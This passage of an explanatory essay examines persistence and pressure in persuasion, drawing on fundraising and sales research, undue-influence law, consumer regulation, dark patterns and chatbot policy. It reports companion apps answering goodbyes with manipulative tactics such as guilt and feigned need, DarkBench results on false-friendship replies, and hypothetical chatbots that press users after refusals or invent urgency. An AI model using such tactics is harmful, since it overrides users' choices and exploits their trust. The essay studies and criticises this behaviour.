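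*Asking a second AI for the opposing case* can supply facts that the first chatbot left out. People rarely ask for the other side unprompted. In the group that received Smith and colleagues' warnings, only 5.5% of all messages, including those sent before the first warning, asked for another perspective. Those requests went to the chatbot with the hidden aim, so a separate one would have been better. The second AI should come from a different operator, though it may still share some of the first one's errors.

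What the user asks for also matters. The question "Is this chatbot manipulating me?" calls for a judgement that the AI in Smith and colleagues' test made badly. A request for the three strongest reasons against buying the repair plan, in 100 words, is easier to answer, and the answer takes less than half a minute to read. The user will probably have to ask each time, because talking to an AI that corrects false claims does not seem to teach people to spot them (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, 2025).

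## What selling under pressure shows about persistence, and how law limits it

Preparation does little to help someone who already knows his answer and agrees only so that the other side will stop asking. Salespeople and fundraisers put people in that position long before chatbots existed. Economists have measured some of the results, and courts and legislators have had to decide how much pressure to allow.

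### Giving in order to escape

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) tested how much people give because they dislike saying no. In 2008 they sent fundraisers to 7,668 households around Chicago, collecting either for a popular local children's hospital or for a little-known research centre in another state. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group's flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and fundraisers did not knock if it was ticked.

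A warning should lead more people to open the door if they enjoy giving, and fewer if they give to escape an awkward moment. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer lowered that figure by about 4 percentage points, and the flyer with the box lowered it by about 10.

The plain flyer made no difference to the share of households that gave. Adding a box that people could tick to refuse lowered the share by about 2 percentage points, from 7% for the hospital and 5% for the research centre, which cut the number of gifts by roughly a third. Almost all the lost gifts were of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, which suggests that the people avoiding the fundraiser were not looking for a more convenient way to donate.

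The 2-point drop is less certain than the drop in door-opening. It is statistically significant only when the two charities are combined. For the hospital, the raw figures show slightly more giving with the box, and the drop appears only after adjusting for which fundraiser worked where and when.

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated how unpleasant it was to refuse. Giving nothing to the hospital's fundraiser felt as bad as losing $3.75, and giving nothing to the research centre's felt as bad as losing $1.44. They assumed that this discomfort shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10. Each dollar given to the hospital therefore removes 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort. That is too little to make a completely unwilling person give, but enough for someone who would get 70 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving a dollar. In this model, pressure works on people who are already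 partway to agreeing. The man at the pharmacy may have been one of them, if he had some wish to quit smoking.

Half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. On average, a fundraising visit for the hospital left a household worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 and raised 24 cents after expenses.

The fundraisers asked only once, so the experiment can't show whether a second or third request makes refusing harder. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers expected similar results from other high-pressure methods, such as telephone appeals, but less so from letters. A chatbot is between the two, because it answers objections as a caller does but is easier to ignore.

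### Using one answer to get another

Some sales methods build a second request on the listener's answer to the first. In the foot-in-the-door method, the persuader gets agreement to a minor request and then asks for more. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser showed in 1966 that Californians who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign were much more likely to accept a large one on their lawn two weeks later.

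*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes a 1960s camera seller's script that works in a similar way. The seller gets a household to agree that $9.97 a year would fit its budget, then asks whether it could send $9.97 a month instead. The total is about $150 either way, but the household now has to pay nearly $120 in the first year instead of $10.

The door-in-the-face sequence follows a request that most people will refuse with a smaller one. In a 1975 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 17% of students agreed when asked only to take young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Among students who had first refused to volunteer every week for two years, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. The pharmacy chatbot used this sequence when it retreated from the full course to a single introductory session.

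Meta-analyses have found that both sequences work on average, though with much smaller effects than those first experiments. A German team repeated the zoo experiment and in 2021 reported results close to the original. The door-in-the-face sequence works best when the same person makes both requests without much delay, which a chatbot can easily do. But the sequence is usually thought to work because people feel they should match a concession with one of their own. A chatbot loses nothing by conceding, so its users may feel less obliged.

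### Signs of overpersuasion

Courts sometimes cancel agreements that someone obtained by pressure alone. Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, resigned in 1964, the day after police arrested him for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. By his account, he had not slept for 40 hours when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment. They told him that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned immediately. A court dismissed the criminal charges a month later, and he sued to get his job back.

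In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, the appeal judge, Fleming (1966), described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It can come from weakness on one side, excessive strength on the other, or both, so in principle a strong enough persuader could unduly influence even an alert and healthy person. But Fleming noted that courts had rarely cancelled a bargain because of strength alone when the persuader had not lied. Buyers who regret a dress or a plot of desert land have to live with their choice. The court ruled only that Odorizzi's claim could go ahead, without deciding whether his account was true.

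Fleming listed seven signs of overpersuasion and wrote that a case usually involves several of them. The signs can be applied to a hypothetical chatbot conversation. A woman who lost her job the previous afternoon opens her credit-card company's app at 1 a.m. to ask whether she can skip a payment. The chatbot recommends a loan to combine her debts and says the interest rate is available only tonight. After each of her three refusals, it makes a new argument and asks her again to sign, and she finally does.

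| Fleming's sign | Does it fit the 1 a.m. loan? |
|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | Partly. She chose the hour, but the company chose to offer a loan then. |
| An unusual place | No. Many people manage their money on a phone at home. |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Yes. The chatbot asks her to sign after every refusal. |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Only if it dwells on the expiring rate. One mention is ordinary selling. |
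| Several persuaders against one person | No. A single program can write as much as several people, but she doesn't face a group. |
| No advisers on the listener's side | Mostly. Her friends are asleep, though she could ask another chatbot. |
| Statements that there is no time to consult advisers | By implication. An offer that ends tonight rules out a call to an adviser in the morning. |

The signs concerning physical presence fit the chatbot worst. In one case Fleming cited, a broker and four other people woke a landowner at 1 a.m. to get her signature, whereas the chatbot woke nobody. An operator could remove the signs that fit best, those concerning urgency, by deleting one sentence about tonight's rate, but the three refusals would remain.

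Repetition is not on the list, although Fleming mentioned cases of "constant importuning" and "persistent nagging" of elderly spouses. The closest case to that of the man at the pharmacy involved a woman in hospital in a plaster cast. An agent spent two hours persuading her to give up her injury claims for a small sum, and she signed to end the interview. The court cancelled the agreement. The man, too, wanted the conversation to end when he typed "Fine", but he was not in pain and had much less to lose.

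Fleming also described how the school district could have asked for the resignation fairly. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi to the office during business hours a day or two later, explained the options, and told him to consult anyone he liked and return with an answer the next day. The facts and the request would have been the same. Fleming objected to the conditions in which Odorizzi had to answer. A court could examine those conditions more easily in a chatbot case because there would be a complete transcript.

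### Persistence in European consumer law

Under Article 8 of the European Union's Directive 2005/29/EC, on unfair commercial practices, a sales practice is aggressive if, through harassment, coercion or undue influence, it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made, or is likely to do so. The factors courts must consider under Article 9 include the practice's "timing, location, nature or persistence".

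The directive's annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to show what effect they had. A seller visiting someone's home may not ignore a request to leave or not to return. Sellers also may not make "persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, e-mail or other remote media". Both bans have an exception for enforcing a contract, to the extent that national law justifies it, so a debt collector might be allowed to make repeated calls that a seller could not.

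If the pharmacy's chatbot had messaged the man about the course every morning for a week after he refused, the ban on remote solicitations would be the obvious rule to apply. The ban applies less clearly to the four replies. Each call or email is a separate contact that the seller starts, whereas the man started this conversation himself, and the annex doesn't specify how many attempts count as persistent. The course was also free, and the directive concerns decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or using contractual rights. A court could more easily apply the directive to the 1 a.m. loan.

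The directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers. A campaign's chatbot that kept arguing about immigration would fall outside it, as would a friend.

### Time to change one's mind

American law has relied heavily on letting buyers cancel. Since the 1970s, a Federal Trade Commission rule has given people three days to back out of most door-to-door purchases. Congress created a similar right for many loans secured by a home, and states have added others for purchases such as gym memberships and dance lessons.

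Witnesses at the Commission's 1971 hearings described persistence much like the pharmacy chatbot's. A Michigan consumer official said that sellers would "stay, and stay, and stay" until they wore down the customer's resistance. Another witness refused a magazine seller twice, and each time the seller started his pitch over. The witness finally subscribed because it seemed the only way to get the man out of his house.

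Few buyers use the right to cancel. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none of whom had used the three-day rule, although many had made purchases it covered. In a companion survey, sellers reported that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days. In Sovern's own survey, 53% of businesses that gave only a written notice said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also explained the right aloud. Businesses that explain it aloud may differ in other ways, so the explanation may not account for the whole gap.

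The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In the 1981 survey, 78% of buyers were very satisfied with what they had bought. Sovern also suggested, in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that sellers may offer better deals because buyers can cancel. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered the question about cost said the rule had cost them little or nothing.

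Buyers with a right to cancel still have to use it, and people who have just given in to pressure may not want to reopen the matter. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research from Deakin University in Australia in which customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

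That result supports a rule under which a sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it later. Sovern mentions a 1970 model law that proposed this for sales made away from the seller's premises. The home-loan rule also began as a delay before signing, when the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before the deal. Negotiators later turned this into a right to cancel afterwards. A delay before signing would protect borrowers who never get round to cancelling.

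Either kind of delay would work less well against a chatbot that kept writing. A door-to-door seller has usually moved on by the second day, but a chatbot could spend all three days answering the buyer's doubts. The buyer gets time to reflect only if the chatbot also has to stop discussing the purchase.

### A refusal that holds next time

A person who refuses a door-to-door seller may have to refuse again next week. Do-not-call lists let one refusal cover later sales calls. Since 2003, Americans have been able to add their phone numbers to a national registry, and telemarketers may not call those numbers to sell things. Companies may still call their recent customers, but a company must stop calling any customer who asks it to.

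The registry exempts political calls and most charities. DellaVigna and colleagues suggested that their findings could justify a similar list for charities, but preferred letting households opt out of a particular visit. The tick-box removed small gifts and left larger ones about the same, so a charity that accepts refusals may lose a smaller share of its donations than of its donors.

These lists work by giving callers a legal reason to stop, so they do little against fraudsters, who are already breaking the law. They also need a record of who refused. A human canvasser may honestly forget a refusal from last spring, but a chatbot's operator can store one for as long as it keeps the customer's account.

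### Machines that ask for money

Evidence from debt collection suggests that some of this pressure depends on the caller being human. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The lender left almost all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less to AI and passed larger ones to people within six days. The researchers compared debts just below the limit with debts just above it. After a month, AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money, and after a year the gap was still about 5 points.

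The lender also randomly assigned some larger debts either to human callers throughout or to AI for the first few days and then to humans. By the fifth day overdue, AI was 12 points behind. The gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, after people had taken over, but barely narrowed further in the following 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also more likely to miss later payments.

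Part of the difference was in borrowers' promises to pay. On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel they owe a machine anything, or may find it less unpleasant to break a promise to one.

The AI was still calling borrowers almost twice a day after nearly a year, long after human callers had cut back, but this did not make up for its weak start. Choi and colleagues think its persistence may help explain why it partly caught up after the first month, although human callers also had less left to collect by then.

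These callers followed scripts in an obviously synthetic voice, and the cases date from 2021 and 2022. A current language model would converse much better, so the gap may partly reflect the callers' clumsy conversation. Better evidence on this point comes from an earlier study that Choi and colleagues cite, in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human sellers did, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began by disclosing that they were AI.

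Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, asked 3,514 Europeans to read the script of a call about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI collector. Readers felt more judged by the human (an average of 2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.09 for the AI) and were slightly more inclined to return a favour to the human. Nobody in the study was actually being pursued for a debt, the two scripts differed in their pauses and waiting times, and two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection company. Still, the results fit the idea that a human caller can make people feel ashamed or obliged in ways that an AI mostly cannot.

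A chatbot with good arguments may not need that kind of pressure, since AI raised more than professional canvassers in the donation experiment described earlier. Using AI for debt collection also doesn't have to mean more calls. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports a Dutch field experiment in which repayments were higher, with fewer calls, when an algorithm chose whom to call than when human officers did.

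### How a chatbot differs from a seller at the door

The case for regulating door-to-door selling rested on facts that often don't apply to chatbots. The seller arrived uninvited, and householders felt they should be polite to a guest. They could not walk out either because, as one witness told the Commission, the seller would still be in the living room. A chatbot's user usually started the conversation and can close the window without offending anyone. If people would pay a few dollars to avoid the discomfort of refusing a person, they would probably pay less to avoid refusing a program.

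The comparison holds better when the user needs something from the operator, as the man at the pharmacy did. It also holds when the chatbot starts the conversation, for example by sending a daily message about a course the user has already refused.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a loan wants to hear arguments, including unwelcome ones, so a chatbot that dropped the subject at the first objection would be a poor adviser. But a person who asks for advice is also trusting the adviser. Fleming noted that most cases of undue influence involve such a relationship of confidence, and the law generally expects more of people whom others have good reason to trust. A chatbot that presents itself as an adviser while selling loans might therefore deserve stricter treatment than a door-to-door seller, whose motive is obvious.

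### What the law offers as a model

Three devices recur in these rules, and each deals with a different way in which persistence can go wrong.

A binding refusal means people only have to refuse once. The tick-box, the ban on returning to someone's home and the do-not-call registry all work this way. This protection would have helped the man at the pharmacy most, because he had decided by his first message. But a refusal needs a defined scope. Turning down a stop-smoking course should not stop the pharmacy from warning him that his tablets interact badly with another drug.

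A delay before commitment helps people who have agreed but might not agree the next day. It would help the woman with the loan, who could talk to a friend or a debt adviser in the morning. It would not prevent the man's four unwanted replies, and it can do harm when waiting is dangerous or expensive.

The law allows less pressure on vulnerable people. Some practices are likely to distort only the decisions of people who are especially susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity. If the trader could foresee this, the EU directive judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. Under Article 9, exploiting a misfortune that the trader knows has impaired the consumer's judgement also counts against the trader. Fleming cited a pregnant widow whose husband's relatives, knowing she was bereaved, persuaded her to sign away her share of his estate a day or two after his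 funeral.

A company with a chatbot may have the same information even if no employee has read it. If the woman at 1 a.m. types that she has just lost her job, the chatbot that offers her the loan has received that message. Courts would have to decide whether the company therefore knows about her misfortune. If they decided that it does not, a company could avoid responsibility by leaving such conversations entirely to the chatbot.

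## Interface designs that wear people down, and chatbots that delay goodbyes

Websites and apps can put pressure on people without a salesperson. In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for interfaces that trick users into doing things. Researchers now apply the term to many designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, including some that involve no trick. A user may understand a request fully and still agree to it because refusing takes more clicks, reading or patience.

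### Designs that use up attention

In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) collected 118 examples that designers, journalists and users had called dark patterns, and sorted them into five strategies. Two of these, nagging and obstruction, work largely by using up people's attention.

Nagging interrupts users, often repeatedly, with something unrelated to what they are doing. Instagram asked people to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK", so nobody could refuse permanently. When drivers tried to stop for the day, Uber's app urged them to keep driving until they reached an arbitrary earnings goal.

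Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be to discourage people from doing it. Stamps.com, for example, required customers to phone during business hours to close an account.

Repeated confirmation, where a site answers a refusal with "Are you sure?", has the repetition of nagging and the extra steps of obstruction, and this scheme has no separate category for it. The four replies at the pharmacy also have both features, since the chatbot interrupted the man's errand and then put more text between him and his tablets after each refusal.

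Gray and colleagues point out that nagging can do well in usability tests. A designer who measures only how smoothly people get through a screen will not learn whether they wanted to see it.

### How much the extra effort matters

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effect of such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They gave Americans a survey about privacy whose questions were decoys, according to Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*. Near the end, the survey offered participants a data protection and identity theft plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although the researchers never charged anyone.

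The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, people who wanted to decline had to click "Other options" and then state that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people had to stay on for at least ten seconds each, and a confusingly worded final question.

Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) show that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of the mild group and 42% of the aggressive group. If people who abandoned the survey count as refusing, the figures are 11%, 25% and 37%. The drop from 42% to 37% implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group quit the survey, which was also the quickest way to refuse the plan.

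Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than better educated ones. The mild version also provoked no backlash, while the aggressive version made people noticeably angrier.

These results support the premise that people agree more often when refusing takes more work, but they do not show how much of the increase came from the extra work alone. Both versions combined several patterns, and some people in the aggressive group may have accepted because they misread the last question.

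### When the pattern is a conversation

Instagram showed everyone the same prompt, but a chatbot can write a different one for each user and respond to the reason the user has just given. It can also phrase the request as concern. A message like "You've had a hard day, and I don't like to leave you alone with it" may keep someone in a conversation more effectively than a pop-up, because ignoring it feels unkind.

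Chatbots that delay goodbyes are harder to investigate than manipulative buttons because their replies vary. A regulator can take a screenshot of a button marked "Not Now" and know what other users saw. A chatbot may answer one user's goodbye with a plea to stay and the next user's with a simple farewell, so an investigator has to hold many conversations and count the pleas.

If a chatbot pleads with 1% of the users who say goodbye, an investigator who says goodbye 200 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one plea. Finding none in 200 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The result would also apply only to users like the ones in the test, and the chatbot may treat someone who has confided in it for months differently.

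### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to companion chatbots instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chatbot records, and in more than 50% of the longest conversations. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to reply.

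De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

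The replies do not prove that anyone at these companies designed the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and a user who chooses a possessive vampire character may expect it to resist a goodbye. But the Flourish result shows that a companion chatbot can routinely let people leave.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies from an app and rated their intention to stop using it.

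| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Claiming to hold the user back physically | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
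| Suggesting that it is too early to leave | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Saying that the chatbot needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") worked by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, and some wrote back only to tell the chatbot off, but anger did not explain why they stayed longer.

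De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person, told that Jessie feared being alone, answered, "You have been more than enough." People don't normally respond politely to a pop-up, and this politeness gave the chatbot another chance to reply.

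The comparison with the neutral goodbye probably exaggerates how much of the delay was due to manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while the hint leaves it open. An innocent question about the user's plans for the evening would also leave it open. An experiment that included such a question could separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of having something left to answer.

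Companies that use the crudest tactics risk losing customers. People who imagined the chatbot grabbing their arm or saying that it needed them were much more inclined to quit the app. The hint kept people longest, yet it did not significantly raise their intention to quit, wish to warn others or belief that the company deserved to be sued. If companies drop whatever drives customers away, they will tend to keep the tactic that users object to least, which also delays them most. However, these people were describing how they would react to an imaginary app, and someone who gets the same hint every evening might tire of it.

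In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint delayed participants about as much after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Those who received it were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did.

### What DarkBench measures

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 language models for six dark patterns, including one called user retention. They wrote 660 prompts to elicit the patterns, partly with the help of language models, and collected one reply to each prompt from every model. Three of the tested models then judged all the replies, including their own.

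DarkBench counts a reply as "user retention" if it tries to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. This appeared in 77% of the relevant replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. That is about twice the rate of manipulative farewells on the five companion apps, but DarkBench does not test what a model does when someone tries to leave.

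The prompts were also meant to provoke the behaviour, so 77% is not the rate in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions that companies give the models in their products, and an instruction to keep users talking could change the results greatly. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence that models differ than of how current chatbots behave. A model that claims to be a friend may make goodbyes harder, but finding out would require testing current models in conversations that include goodbyes.

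### Longer conversations and persuasion

Prolonging a conversation is different from persuading someone within it. Jessie's hint contained no argument, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed an opinion or bought something. A chatbot can also persuade someone without prolonging the conversation, as the single 200-word messages in Hackenburg's experiments did.

But a persuader can use the time a delayed goodbye provides. The hint kept people about 82 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye did, which is enough to read around 340 words at 250 words a minute. That is slightly more than one reply from the unrestricted AI in the experiments with expert persuaders.

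One more reply may add little when the conversation is already about the persuader's subject, since opinions in the small study by Moore and colleagues moved mostly in the first replies. An extra reply could matter more when the persuader is still waiting for a chance to raise the subject. The chatbot in the eight-week stealth experiment got few such chances, and a companion that kept people talking would get more. Longer conversations can also build trust, which a persuader can use weeks later.

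The distinction affects which rules would help. A ban on false or one-sided arguments would not cover Jessie's hint, and a limit on conversation length would not have helped the man at the pharmacy, whose exchange took a few minutes.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only when this leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

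Few of these cases clearly meet all of the conditions. A user who stays 82 seconds longer because of a hint has arguably made a distorted decision, but has lost very little. According to the act's preamble, harm can accumulate, so a regulator might have a case against an app that kept a lonely user up every night for months. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot's tactics, and not the user's loneliness, had caused the harm. The pharmacy's chatbot would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because it told the truth and the course was good for the man. The 1 a.m. loan is a stronger case, since the wrong loan can do serious financial damage.

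Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that the act was not written for relationships between people and chatbots. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, addresses them directly. Both companion chatbots that minors can use and general chatbots would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company can test for harm that may appear only over time. A test like the one De Freitas and colleagues used could not detect dependency, though it could check how a chatbot responds to farewells in an afternoon.

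### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

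The proposal would also add interface designs to the list of practices that are always unfair. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) summarises reports on a leaked draft that lists ten such designs. One is repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made, much as the pharmacy's chatbot did. Courts might still have to decide whether a chatbot's sentences count as part of its "interface", as its buttons do.

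Changing the definition of "transactional decisions" could matter just as much for delayed goodbyes. Consumer law on unfair practices protects these decisions, which people mostly associate with buying. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal expressly counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. A company could therefore break the rules by manipulating someone into staying, even if that person spent no money.

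Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would also have to let adults disable features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended this effect or should have foreseen it. According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft extended this requirement to AI that simulates a relationship to keep people interacting. But the setting helps only people who find it and decide to use it, and someone attached to a companion may not want to. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues more broadly in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

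The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the measures would save consumers €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. With the value of lost time included, the estimated saving is €13.7 billion a year. Those figures imply that lost time makes up more than a third of the yearly benefit. Companies' continuing costs would be about €678 million a year.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the German government has questioned the need to replace the directive. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

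### Reminders to take a break

Some laws require chatbots to interrupt long conversations. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, covers users of all ages. Operators must notify users at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterwards that they are not talking to a human, but need not suggest a break. Both laws exclude ordinary customer-service bots, so neither would apply to the pharmacy.

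In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that proposed a shorter interval, with a pop-up after two hours of continuous use. The rules would also prohibit emotional companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. If a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or typing certain words, the service would have to end promptly.

Jessie's hint worked after five minutes, but intervals of two or three hours miss a lot of heavy use. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every evening spends more than ten hours a week with it without ever reaching either limit.

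Online gambling offers some evidence on whether such messages get people to stop. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. When players saw a plain version, 0.67% stopped. When the message also said that few people play so long and that longer play does not improve the odds, the share roughly doubled to 1.39%. Chatbot users may respond differently, since they are not trying to win back money, but these results give little reason to expect much from a reminder alone.

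The experiment with Jessie suggests one reason a reminder might fail. After 15 minutes, a pop-up told all participants that their required time had ended and that they would now say goodbye. Those who got a neutral reply left within seconds, on average, while those who got the hint stayed for more than a minute and a half. They were paid volunteers who had finished a task, so they were more ready to leave than a devoted user would be. Even so, one sentence from the chatbot delayed them, and a law that requires only a pop-up would not stop a chatbot from sending it.

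## How a chatbot should behave when it could press a point

A law can require a break reminder, but the model's training and its operator's instructions determine what the chatbot writes next. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. These documents cover manipulation and respect for people's choices at length, but are much vaguer about how often a chatbot may return to a subject and how much it may write to someone who wants it to stop.

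### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its general-access models. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good. The document accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

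Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that a slight influence on each could affect a whole society. Operators can't switch off the ban on manipulating users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency. The 1 a.m. loan offer would break that rule if the interest rate was really available all week.

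The guidance closest to addressing persistence is about programming. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. At the pharmacy, a chatbot following this guidance would mention the stop-smoking course, perhaps give a reason, and then renew the prescription.

But the pharmacy is an operator, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow an operator's instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, and to give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Promoting a health course easily passes that test. Promoting it again after a refusal probably passes too, since many respectable shops train staff to ask twice.

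Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. But Askell and colleagues accept that rules work better in some situations, including when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. An operator with a sign-up target has that incentive, so a firm rule about refusals would fit Anthropic's reasoning.

### How OpenAI's position changed

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours for the company's models. The draft, *Model Spec* (2024), said the assistant should aim to inform people without influencing them. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the assistant could state the facts but should accept the user's right to disagree.

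Taken literally, this default forbids too much, because a chatbot that may not try to change anyone's mind can't urge a man to stop sending his savings to a swindler. It was also only a default, so the pharmacy, as the operator, could have overridden it and instructed its chatbot to promote the course.

OpenAI took a different approach in its 2025 rewrite of the Model Spec, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", the rewrite states that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions. This allows a chatbot to disagree with someone. According to the October 2025 version, the assistant may politely push back against a request that seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting the user's final decision (OpenAI, 2025).

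The ban on steering covers concealing relevant facts and emphasising them selectively, the methods the bookshop's chatbot used to sell sponsored novels. But the ban applies to the assistant's own agenda. OpenAI also forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. The assistant may, however, help an operator earn revenue. In another example, a shop instructs the assistant to steer customers who ask about competitors back to the shop's own products, and the assistant properly does so.

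OpenAI gives operators this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business. That does little to protect a man who has only one pharmacy nearby and can't easily switch.

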